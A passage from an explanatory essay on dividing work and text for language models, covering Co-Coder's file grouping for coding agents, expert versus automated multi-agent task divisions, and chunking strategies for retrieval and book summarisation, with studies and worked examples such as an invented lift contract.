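|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| AB and CD | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| AC and BD | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| Four workers | 30 | 12 | 42 |

D has to wait for B, which has to wait for A, so no division can take less than 30 hours. Giving one worker the interviews and the other the rent figures reaches this minimum, and only one finding has to pass between them. The division into AC and BD follows the flowchart, with one worker collecting material and the other analysing it. It would be just as fast if communication took no time, but the time spent communicating makes it worse than not dividing the task at all.

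The choice also depends on α. The division by subject beats a single worker when α is below 10, but the flowchart division does so only when α is below about 0.9. There are only 15 ways to group four subtasks, so we could check them all by hand. Ten subtasks can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so larger projects need a method for finding good groups.

### How Co-Coder groups files

In Co-Coder, a language model first writes a blueprint of the program, which lists the planned files, the functions in each one and the other files each one depends on. Another model call scores the blueprint for completeness, correct dependencies and consistent data types. If the average score is below 7 out of 10, the model revises the blueprint, for up to three rounds.

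Co-Coder estimates the weight of a dependency from the names that two files share. A name counts 2 in the file that defines it and 1 in a file that refers to it as a type of input. Suppose a billing file defines only *Invoice*, while a mail file defines *Mailer* and takes an *Invoice* as input. Their scores for *Invoice* and *Mailer* are (2, 0) and (1, 2). Co-Coder computes the cosine of the angle between these lists, which is 2/(2√5) ≈ 0.45, and multiplies it by 10 to get a weight of about 4.5. Linked files with no names in common get a weight of 0.1.

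A few files are connected to so much of the project that they would pull everything into one group. Simon noticed the same problem in economics, where most industries have strong links to consumption even if they have few links to one another. Co-Coder makes each of these *hub* files a separate piece. A file is a hub if more than 40% of the other files depend on it, or if it depends on more than 40% of them.

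Community detection, a clustering method, then looks for groups of files that are linked more strongly to each other than to other files. In pyjwt, a Python library with 12 files and 27 dependencies, Co-Coder found one hub and made six groups, the largest with four files. An agent starts on each file once the files it depends on are ready, so it can read their actual interfaces instead of guessing.

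The developers tested Co-Coder on 28 Python projects, 10 small ones from the DevEval benchmark and 18 mostly larger ones from CodeProjectEval. All the systems used GPT-5 mini and received the same blueprint. The table gives averages over three runs. The pass rate is the share of each project's tests that the finished program passed.

| System | DevEval: passed | Time | Cost | CodeProjectEval: passed | Time | Cost |
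|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Giving every file its own agent raised costs by 44% and 60% and improved the programs only slightly. The agents wrote files with conflicting interfaces and then spent time redoing them. Related failures occur when developers merge patches that agents wrote separately. Co-Coder passed the most tests on both benchmarks and cost less than the single agent. On the larger projects it also took less than half as long, but about two thirds of the tests still failed, and no system passed any tests on two of the projects.

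It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the grouping. Co-Coder beat one agent per file by 10.4 points on DevEval and 10.8 on CodeProjectEval, but the two systems also differ in their schedules. Results for individual projects suggest that the grouping doesn't explain the whole gain. On TextCNN, every one of Co-Coder's groups contained a single file, yet the program passed 5.0 of 10 tests, compared with 2.7 for one agent per file. The difference may be due to the order of work or to chance, since the result for one agent per file varied a lot between runs. On Hybrid_Images, which has only one file to write, Co-Coder took 179 seconds and the single agent took 296, so the placement of boundaries can't explain the gain in speed.

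The developers also report that the gain over a single agent was larger in projects with more dependencies per file, with a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects. They measured the gain as the number of additional tests passed, which favours projects with many tests. When the gain is measured as a share of each project's tests, the correlation is close to zero, largely because of one small project, csvs-to-sqlite. Without that project, it is about 0.4. It's plausible that grouping helps more where files depend heavily on one another, but 16 projects are too few to settle it.

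### An expert's division against automated ones

The largest reported gain from a well-chosen division comes from the investor problems in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares an expert's design with six systems that create or select a design automatically. Each of the 588 test problems contains a month of share prices and the transactions of two to six investors, each of whom still has one open trade. The model has to find which investor could have reached a given profit earliest, or latest, by completing that trade.

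For each investor, the model must look up past prices, calculate the profit so far, derive the price needed in the open trade and find the dates with such a price. These steps depend heavily on one another, but the investors' results are combined only in the final comparison. In the expert's system, one agent reads the names, targets and question. A program then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculations. Finally, ordinary code compares the dates. The price tables are a hub that every chain needs, and the extracting agent reduces them to the few relevant prices.

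With GPT-5, the results were as follows.

| System | Correct | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.5% | $147 |
| Most common of five answers | 57.0% | $478 |
| MAS-Orchestra (automated) | about 63% | $910 |
| DyLAN (automated) | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Zero (automated) | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| ADAS (automated) | 20.2% | $427 |
| Expert's division | 96.5% | $555 |

The two remaining automated systems, AFlow and MaAS, scored 56.9% and 54.5%. The expert's division also raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 26.1% to 36.1%, at about a third of the cost of asking five times. GPT-4o barely improved because it kept making retrieval and calculation mistakes even within a single investor's chain.

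The automated systems mostly did not look for boundaries. Seven of 14 final designs that AFlow produced across the paper's benchmarks ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. MAS-Orchestra assigned every investor problem either to agents that debate or to an agent that revises its own answer. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of finding a task's structure than for the harm of misplacing a boundary.

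We also can't attribute the whole 39.5-point gain over repeated answers to dividing the task by investor. The expert's system filtered out irrelevant prices and left the final comparison to code, and either could help even if the task weren't divided. It also isn't clear that the gain came from avoiding long contexts. Jwalapuram and colleagues estimate that the average problem is about 4,300 tokens, although elsewhere they describe the price data as more than 50,000. They also designed the test to divide neatly, and the expert knew its structure in advance.

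### Dependencies that nobody listed

A planner usually has to draw the arrows before anyone has done the work. Suppose the interview analysis in the rent report also needs the rent figures, because tenants complain of increases that only the figures can confirm. If the planner misses this dependency, the formula gives 31 for the division into AB and CD, but the correct value is 31 + *x*, where *x* is the weight of the missing arrow.

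If *x* is above 5, giving A to one worker and B, C and D to the other would have been better, for a total of 36. If *x* is above 9, even leaving the report undivided would have been better. The total is 31 + *x* only if someone notices that the figures are needed and passes them on. Otherwise the report may repeat a false complaint.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a plan that omits the arrow from reading a file to analysing it, so the analysis can start too early. The proposed system checks each step's inputs when it runs and can catch such errors. But the check can only detect a missing input if the plan lists that input as necessary. The worker who assumed a one-month notice period had every listed input, but nobody had listed the definition on page 2.

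Unnecessary arrows are usually less harmful. They make some workers wait needlessly, and the system's checks don't detect them, but the result can still be correct. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow. But too many arrows can eliminate the speed gained by working in parallel. If almost every file in a project depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and completes them one after another.

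Some systems try to find faulty arrows before the work begins. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) has a system simulate its plan and look for missing steps, incorrect dependencies and pieces whose inputs and outputs don't match. *GNNVerifier* (2026) distinguishes arrows that join incompatible steps from arrows that join compatible steps but don't serve the user's request. Checking data types can catch the first kind, but catching the second requires some understanding of the request. *GNNVerifier* reports fewer errors of both kinds after its corrections. But a model that missed a dependency while planning may miss it again while checking.

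Simon's remarks on outlines suggest why people miss dependencies too. An outline can show relations between the main parts and within each part, but not between a detail in one part and a detail in another, so this information tends to get lost. Someone who uses an outline to divide a task is therefore likely to miss the dependencies that cross the boundaries.

*GRADE* (2026), a method for recording what agents do, starts from the fact that even a complete log of the finished work shows who acted and in what order but not what each step relied on. Some dependencies are visible because an agent opened a particular file or database row, and extra logging can reveal more. For the rest, *GRADE* has to make an assumption, the weakest being that every step used everything before it. Such records can improve the dependency arrows for the next similar project, particularly in programming, where agents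 open named files. But a writer who relies on a definition from forty pages earlier may leave no record of it.

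## Dividing documents so that passages can be found and understood alone

Unlike someone who divides a report among workers for a known job, someone who divides an archive for a model to search doesn't know what people will ask, and so can't know which dependencies will matter. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program cuts documents into chunks and stores them. When a user asks a question, a search selects the few chunks that match it best, and a model answers from those. The search therefore has to identify a relevant chunk, and the model has to interpret it, without the chunks around it.

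Most systems search by *embedding*. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the question's list with each chunk's, usually by cosine, as Co-Coder does with files. Many systems also use BM25, an older formula that scores matching words and is better at finding an exact error code. A small archive needs neither method. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024), a collection under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole. Many archives are too large for that, even with today's context windows.

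### Ways to cut

*Fixed-length chunking* cuts after a set number of tokens, words or sentences, regardless of content. Neighbouring chunks may overlap. *Structural chunking* uses the author's own divisions, such as paragraphs, headings and numbered clauses. A recursive version splits at the largest divisions first, then at smaller ones where a chunk is still too long. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes cAST, which cuts program code along its syntax tree so that boundaries fall between grammatical units such as functions.

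*Semantic chunking* tries to place the boundaries where the topic changes. A typical version has five steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Compute an embedding for each sentence. In the version in *SKETCH* (2024), each embedding also covers the neighbouring sentences.
3. Calculate the similarity between each sentence and the next.
4. Cut wherever the similarity falls below a threshold.
5. Join any chunk below a minimum length to its more similar neighbour, and split any chunk above a maximum length where its sentences are least similar.

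The threshold can be a fixed number or depend on the document. A common setting is to cut between the least similar 5% of pairs of neighbouring sentences. In a long document, the chunks then average about 20 sentences, however often the topic changes.

### A lift contract

Here is part of an invented contract for maintaining a lift, with its sentences numbered.

> **6. Access.** (1) The Owner shall keep the machine room locked.
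>
> **7. Emergencies.** (2) An Emergency is any breakdown that stops the lift. (3) The Owner shall report it by telephone. (4) The term does not cover failures of the mains supply.
>
> **8. Attendance.** (5) The Contractor shall send an engineer within two hours of an Emergency, subject to clause 9. (6) For anything else, the limit is three days.
>
> **9. Night calls.** (7) A call received after 10 pm counts as received at 7 am the next day. (8) The Contractor shall keep a record of calls.

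For semantic chunking, suppose that the similarities between neighbouring sentences are as follows.

| 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.30 puts cuts after sentences 1, 3, 4 and 6. This leaves sentences 1 and 4 alone, so a minimum length of two sentences requires each to join a neighboring chunk. Sentence 1 joins sentences 2 and 3. Sentence 4, the exception, joins sentences 5 and 6 because it is more similar to sentence 5 than to sentence 3. No chunk exceeds a maximum of four sentences, so the final chunks are sentences 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8.

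Suppose the owner asks twice when an engineer must come. The first time, a power cut has stopped the lift at noon, and the right answer is within three days. The second time, the motor has failed at 11 pm, stopping the lift, and the owner has telephoned at once. The right answer is then by 9 am. Suppose also that each search returns two chunks, one about the lift stopping (sentence 2) and one about sending an engineer (sentence 5).

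| Method | Chunks | Chunks returned | Power cut at noon | Motor failure at 11 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences each | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1–2, 5–6 | By 2 pm (wrong) | By 1 am (wrong) |
| The same, with one sentence of overlap | 1–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 | 2–4, 4–6 | Within three days | By 1 am (wrong) |
| One clause each | 1, 2–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 2–4, 5–6 | Within three days | By 1 am (wrong) |
| Semantic | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 | 1–3, 4–6 | Within three days | By 1 am (wrong) |

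With fixed-length chunks, the model gets the definition of an Emergency without its exception. Also returning the chunk with the exception might not have helped much, because nothing in that chunk shows what "the term" in sentence 4 refers to. Overlap and semantic chunking give the right answer partly by luck. The overlap includes the exception only because it is right next to a boundary. Semantic chunking separates the exception from the definition, so the answer depends on the search returning both chunks.

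None of the methods gets the night call right, because clause 9 is always in a chunk that the search doesn't return. Cutting at clauses always separates clauses 8 and 9. But the words "subject to clause 9" at least show that something is missing, and a careful model could request the clause. Sentence 2 mentions no exception, so that mistake is harder to notice.

### Does semantic chunking repay its cost?

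Qu, Bao and Tu (2024), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, compared fixed-length and semantic chunks, as well as a clustering method that can join sentences from different parts of a document. The distance between sentences *a* and *b* in a document of *n* sentences is

*d* = λ|*a* − *b*|/*n* + (1 − λ)(1 − cosine similarity),

so λ sets how much position counts relative to meaning. At λ = 1 only position counts, and the method amounts to fixed-length chunking.

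Most standard test documents are too short to need cutting, so for six of their ten collections, Qu and colleagues joined short, unrelated documents into texts of about 100 sentences. The table shows their average results when five chunks are returned. The scores are F1, which combines the share of results that are relevant with the share of relevant items found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Fixed length | Semantic | Clustering |
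|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right document: six stitched collections | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Finding the right document: four ordinary collections | 86 | 83 | 84 |
| Finding the sentences with the evidence: five ordinary collections | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Semantic chunking did better than fixed-length chunking only on stitched documents, where the topic changes abruptly at every seam, and that advantage partly reflects the metric. In one stitched collection, NQ, each question has a single relevant document. When only the first result counted, fixed-length chunks scored 93 and semantic chunks 92. When five results counted, the scores were 44 and 64. If one of the retrieved documents is the right one, five chunks from five documents give an F1 of 33, while five chunks from three documents give 50. The fixed-length method lost points for the results that came after the right answer. Smaller chunks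 do well on this measure because several from the right document can fill the list.

Most larger tests since then have also found that semantic chunking isn't worth it. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of relevant documents that appeared among the first 100 results. In a collection of 10,000 web documents, that share averaged 79% across three embedding models with 512-token chunks and 77% with semantic chunks. With a million documents, the figures were 56% and 49%. The paper used only one setting for each method, so better-tuned semantic chunks might have done somewhat better.

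Śmigielski and colleagues found a small advantage for a recursive semantic method over fixed-length chunking. It put a relevant chunk among the first five results for 89.4% of questions, compared with 87.7%, and its answers scored 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.76. It took 4.9 minutes on average to divide a collection, while fixed-length chunking took less than a second. The advantage looks much larger in recall, the share of relevant chunks that appear among the first ten results, at 54% compared with 45%. But where a question had no marked answer passage, every chunk of the right document counted as relevant, so a method that makes half as many chunks can double its recall without finding anything new. On NovelQA, a collection of whole novels that can each have thousands of chunks, recall was 0.92% for the semantic method and 0.44% for fixed length, even though both put a relevant chunk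 among the first five for at least 90% of questions.

*Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) used ten questions about each of 13 theses. On questions about a thesis's content, the median answer score was about 0.65 for fixed-length and recursive chunks and 0.40 for clusters. Chunk length may also explain part of this gap, because the target length for clusters was three sentences, while the other chunks had up to 150 words, which is probably about twice as long. The automatic judge failed to produce one of its two measures in 44% of cases, so the exact scores mean little.

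The best chunk length also seems to depend on the kind of text. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance*, cut a mathematics textbook and a narrative text into sentences, paragraphs, pages and chapters. Paragraphs worked best for the textbook, and sentences by far the best for the narrative. In their conclusion they recommend larger chunks for narrative texts, which contradicts their results.

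Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, found nearly the opposite with questions about 100 literary works. Their best method was LumberChunker, in which a language model reads the paragraphs and marks changes of topic. Averaged over four embedding models, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.45 for paragraphs and 0.42 for fixed-length chunks. It had no such advantage in finding the right document in a collection. It was also much slower, processing about one document a second, while paragraph chunking processed 1,854. Zhou and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if it overlapped at all with the passage containing the answer, which favours long chunks. For paragraph chunks tested with one embedding model, length and score had a correlation of 0.57.

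Such a rule can reward useless chunks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a chunk with only one line of a target function shouldn't count as fully relevant. The chunk should contain the evidence the task needs, such as the function's complete signature and the relevant branch.

### Cutting at headings, and overlapping

The advantage of structural chunking varies greatly between studies. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods in six fields, including law. Groups of paragraphs scored about 0.46 and fixed windows of characters scored less than 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant results near the top. But structural chunks are often much longer than other chunks. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*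 (2026), the same files produced 911 structural chunks, 4,014 fixed-length ones and 10,685 semantic ones. Having fewer chunks makes the index smaller and faster, but the difference in length makes it hard to tell whether better results come from where the documents are cut or from how long the chunks are.

Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, separated the effect of structure from that of length by giving fixed-length and structural chunks almost the same average length, about 250 tokens. They used 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 scientific papers, and a language model inferred the sections from text without headings. The best version began each structural chunk with its document and section titles. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.022 higher on Wikipedia and 0.012 higher on the papers than fixed-length chunks to which a model had added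 explanatory context.

Moving from plain fixed-length chunks to plain structural ones improved scores two to four times as much as adding document titles did. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tried titles from other documents as a placebo. Real titles scored 0.010 and 0.016 higher than the placebos. These gains are consistent but small, so length may account for much of the larger gap in the comparison of 36 methods.

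However, scores fell by 0.033 and 0.015 when the system used the structure to narrow the search, first choosing five sections and then searching mainly within them. On the scientific papers, the chosen sections included one with the evidence for at most a fifth of the questions.

Overlap has little measured benefit here, as in the tests of parallel reading with overlaps of 1,000 tokens. Qu and colleagues found no notable gain from repeating one sentence. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) tested overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens with a limit on how much text the search could return. In English, the share of evidence found fell by 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points respectively, though the first drop could be due to chance. In Chinese, it hardly changed. The drops likely occurred because repeated sentences took up space that other evidence could have filled. In the lift contract,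 one overlapping sentence was enough to save an answer, but such cases seem too rare to justify the space that overlap takes up.

### Adding context to each chunk

*Contextual retrieval* keeps the same boundaries and adds a short explanation to every chunk. Anthropic's example is the sentence "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Before each chunk is stored, a language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens of context for the chunk. In this example, it writes that the sentence comes from a filing on ACME's results for the second quarter of 2023. Both the embedding and the BM25 index then include the added text.

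In Anthropic's tests, 5.7% of relevant items were missing from the first 20 search results. Adding context to each chunk before computing its embedding reduced this to 3.7%. Also using BM25 on the expanded chunks reduced it to 2.9%, and having another model re-rank the best 150 candidates reduced it to 1.9%. The last two figures include any gains that BM25 and re-ranking would produce without added context, so the drop to 3.7% is the best measure of the context's own effect. Adding the context cost about $1.02 per million document tokens, because the model could reuse its processing of each document for all its chunks.

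Later tests found smaller gains or none. In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) tested added context with 50 questions on medical texts. It raised their best embedding model's score from 0.303 to 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from 0.289 to 0.317 when they also used BM25 and re-ranking. With a million documents from KILT, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, Caspari and colleagues found 93.8% of relevant documents with added context, 93.9% with plain chunks, and 94.1% with the document's title added. Adding the title cost almost nothing, while they estimate that adding context to only 10,000 KILT documents through a commercial service would cost between $9.60 and $14.73. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that fixed-length chunks with added context did worse than plain structural chunks.

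The choice of documents probably explains much of the disagreement. A passage in an encyclopaedia usually names its subject, so an explanation adds little, while company filings are full of phrases like "the company". Caspari and colleagues also counted any result from the right document as correct, so they couldn't tell whether the added context helped to find the right passage within it.

A note that helps the search find a chunk may not help the model answer the question. For clause 8 of the lift contract, the note "from a lift maintenance contract, on response times" would make the chunk easier to find, but the model could still get both answers wrong. A better note would explain that Emergencies exclude power cuts and that calls after 10 pm count from 7 am. Anthropic's instruction is to write a short context that improves search, so a model might reasonably write the first note. The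 model also has to write the note before anyone has asked a question.

### Embedding the document before cutting it

*Late chunking* reverses the usual order by cutting the text after embedding it. An embedding model first processes the whole document, or as much of it as fits, and produces a list of numbers for every token. Each token's numbers reflect the text around it, so those for "the term" in sentence 4 can reflect the definition in sentence 2. The program then cuts the text into chunks and averages the numbers within each one. This method doesn't need a language model to write extra text.

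Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original finding that late chunking helps find documents in a collection, but they also found that it made passages within a book harder to find. The table gives the average change in score over six ways of dividing the text.

| Embedding model | Finding a document in a collection | Finding a passage in a book |
|---|---|---|
| Jina v2 | +6% | −5% |
| Jina v3 | +6% | −30% |
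| Nomic | +3% | −53% |
| E5-large | +6% | −4% |

Much of the gain came from *propositions*, chunks that each contain a single fact and so have little context. Their scores improved by 16% to 27% but mostly remained below those of paragraphs. For ordinary fixed-length chunks, the average change ranged from −1% to +7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that late chunking makes the chunks of one document more alike. This makes a book about whales easier to distinguish from other books, but makes its passages harder to distinguish from each other.

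Results elsewhere are mixed. In Caspari and colleagues' test on a million web documents, late chunking found 49% of the relevant ones, compared with 56% for ordinary chunks. In Merola and Singh's tests on medical texts, it changed the scores of three embedding models only slightly but lowered BGE-M3's from 0.246 to 0.070. It might help to train embedding models to make better use of the surrounding document, as *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) does. Its reported indexing time, excluding training, was about 15 milliseconds a document, compared with 1,891 for contextual retrieval. However, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, could not reproduce the method's accuracy.

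Late chunking also changes only the search. The model that answers the question still gets the original words, so if the search finds only clause 8, the phrase "subject to clause 9" refers to text the model hasn't received.

### Following cross-references

Jalocha and Michelsen built a test of this problem from Danish and Polish legal documents. In their example, someone asks whose costs are reimbursed if a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The answer is in a chunk about reimbursing the police "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", but only paragraph 4(1), in another chunk, mentions the officer's fault. The search has to return the chunk with the answer, although its wording doesn't show that it is relevant.

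With contextual retrieval, the best systems put the right chunk among the first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Jalocha and Michelsen deliberately made the test hard by removing questions that a search without context could already answer. About a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were faulty, so even a perfect system might not score 100%. They trace most of the remaining failures to the model that writes the added context. Even when the search found the right chunk, the paragraph that the chunk referred to often ranked higher.

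Software can detect legal cross-references automatically, which is how Jalocha and Michelsen found suitable passages for their questions. A retrieval system could use the same method to fetch clause 9 whenever it returns a chunk containing the words "subject to clause 9". That would correct the answer about the night call without moving any boundary. Defined terms are harder, because the capital letter in "Emergency" suggests that a definition exists but doesn't show where it is. The exception to sentence 2 is also harder to find, because sentence 2 doesn't refer to it.

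References between documents are harder still. As *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, contextual retrieval adds information only from the document that a chunk comes from. If a letter signed a year later extends the lift contractor's limit from two hours to four, the model that writes the note for clause 8 isn't given the letter, and the chunk still states the old limit.

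## Dividing a book in order to summarise it

A summary of a book has to draw on every chunk, whereas a search can leave most of them unread. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books when its context window held only 2,048 tokens. A program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarised the result. After about three rounds of joining, one summary of the whole book remained.

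They chose the task because it is hard for people to supervise. Someone has to read a whole book to judge a summary of it, and they estimated that this would cost over 50 times as much per example as checking the summary of a short passage. But the people who gave the feedback compared each summary only with its immediate input. At the upper levels, that input was a set of other summaries, so mistakes from lower levels counted as true.

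Readers then rated the model's summaries of 40 popular books published in 2020. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were clearly worse than those written by people. The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors of every step. The most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters and attributed one person's actions to another. Moving the cuts in the text at random also changed the summaries considerably, even with the model's own randomness switched off.

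One of the errors came directly from a boundary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Without the rest of the chapter, the worker reported a marriage proposal.

### Merging and updating

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared two procedures that need no special training. *Hierarchical merging* follows the same plan as the OpenAI system, with ordinary prompts:

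1. Cut the book into chunks.
2. Summarise each chunk separately.
3. Join neighbouring summaries until they fill a prompt, and summarise them together.
4. Repeat the third step until one summary is left.

*Incremental updating* carries a single running summary through the book:

1. Summarise the first chunk.
2. Give the model this summary and the next chunk, and ask it to update the summary.
3. If the summary has grown beyond a set length, ask the model to compress it.
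4. Repeat the second and third steps to the end of the book.

*BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses both for books that exceed a model's context window. The table shows what is missing at each point for a book divided into eight chunks.

| | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| The worker on chunk 5 has | Chunk 5 | Chunk 5 and a summary of chunks 1–4 |
| It lacks | The rest of the book | The text of chunks 1–4, and everything in chunks 6–8 |
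| The final step has | Summaries of all the parts | Chunk 8 and a summary of chunks 1–7 |

Some versions of merging also give workers earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues gave each worker as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, and Chang and colleagues added them at some of the merging steps. No version of either procedure tells a worker what happens later in the book.

Suppose a clerk buys a barometer in chapter 2 of a detective novel, and a missing will turns up inside it in chapter 30. The worker who summarises chapter 2 has no reason to mention the purchase. The final step of merging then has no record of where the barometer came from, and neither does the worker on chapter 30 who updates a running summary. Wu and colleagues expected this problem with mysteries, and also with love or resentment that builds up through small signs, each too minor for a chapter summary.

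Telling the workers what to look for helps. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the prompt at every step. By their own count, the final text answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. As in the second-smallest number example, the gain came from changing what the workers returned. But the whole procedure must be repeated for each question, and someone who wants a general summary has no question to give the workers.

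### Errors in summaries of 100 new books

Famous books make poor tests because models may know them from training. When Wu and colleagues changed the names in a Harry Potter book, their model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. Chang and colleagues therefore bought 100 books published within the past year, averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarised each book in chunks of 4,096 tokens, using both procedures. Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote down their questions.

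They marked 1,193 passages, 353 in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. Chang and colleagues sorted these into eight types. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Type of error | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Entity omission: a person, place or object lacks an explanation | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission: key details of an event are missing | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission: a reason or motive is missing | 1.21 | 2.75 |
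| Discontinuity: the time or point of view jumps | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication: the same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience: a detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Language: the grammar or wording is unclear | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Inconsistency: the summary contradicts itself | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The raw counts exaggerate the difference. The rates add up to about 13 errors per 100 sentences for merging and 22 for updating, a ratio of 1.7, while the ratio of the counts is 2.4. These figures imply that the updated summaries were longer, at about 38 sentences each compared with 28.

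Many entity omissions look like unresolved references. One summary mentioned "a mysterious man" without explaining who he was. The inconsistencies look like contradictions between pieces, which also arise when models write new stories in parts. In one summary, a character named Proctor conducts the wedding of his brother Malcolm and Cynthia, who is apparently his mother. Inconsistency is the only type of error that was more frequent with merging, but the difference is about 29 cases against 37 in the longer summaries, so it could easily be chance.

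The proofreaders never saw the books, so the study measures how confusing the summaries are, and a clear but false summary would score well. Chang and colleagues found factual errors when they looked at individual summaries. GPT-4, for example, described one character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

The study also can't show how many of the errors came from boundaries, because any short summary of a long novel will mention characters it has no room to introduce, and no model in the study summarised an undivided book for comparison. Other proofreaders who checked the marked passages agreed that about 80% of them were confusing.

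Although the merged summaries had fewer confusing passages, the proofreaders preferred them overall by only 54 to 44 in 100 paired comparisons, a margin small enough to be chance. They preferred merging for its structure, by 59 to 35, but updating for its level of detail, by 83 to 11.

### Why the running summary did worse

Updating does not produce fewer omissions than merging, even though each worker starts with an account of what has already happened. Chang and colleagues suggest that the instructions for updating are too complicated. A worker that updates has to decide what to add from the new chunk, what to remove from the old summary and whether to reorganise it, while a worker that merges only has to summarise.

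The number of rewrites probably matters too. A detail from the first chunk of a 190,000-token book has to survive about 46 updates, but only a few steps if summaries are merged instead. If one update removes the sentence that introduces a character but keeps a later mention, the summary has an entity omission, and no later worker has the text needed to repair it.

Tests with longer chunks support this explanation. In these tests, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of the proofreaders to look for the same eight types of error. The score is the percentage of sentences with none of these errors. The results for Claude 2, a 2023 model, were as follows:

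| Chunk length | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With the longer chunks, an average book needs only two updates instead of about 92, and the disadvantage of updating disappears. The longer chunks did not improve merging.

Part of the improvement may have come from leaving things out. The updated summaries shrank from 657 tokens to 494 on average, and a shorter summary leaves fewer things unexplained. With the longer chunks, Claude 2 also tended to omit important events from the beginning or middle of a book, which a score based on the summary alone can't reflect. Its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, left out the first generation's entire story.

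### Returning to the source when merging

Merging can turn a small mistake into a large one, because the later steps have only the summaries and cannot check them against the book. If the merging step for *Pride and Prejudice* receives the false proposal of marriage along with a later scene in which the couple are barely on speaking terms, it might write that the two have broken off their engagement. The summary would then contain two false events, and the second would make the first more believable.

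Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to prevent this by giving the merging steps passages from the original text, either with the summaries or instead of them. They chose the passages in three ways. In one, a separate model extracted the most important sentences from each chunk. In another, a search used the chunk's summary to find matching passages. In the third, the summarising model cited passages as it wrote, and the program kept those cited most often.

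The tests covered 194 recent novels and 151 American court cases, split into chunks of 8,000 tokens. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B. The score, from 0 to 100, compares each summary with an expert's. Both are broken into single facts, and the score combines the shares of each summary's facts that the other supports.

| What the merging steps received | Novels | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
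| Summaries only (ordinary merging) | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 |
| Summaries and passages found by search | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| Extracted sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 |
| Passages found by search only | 25.4 | 43.8 |
| Cited passages only | 21.8 | 40.6 |

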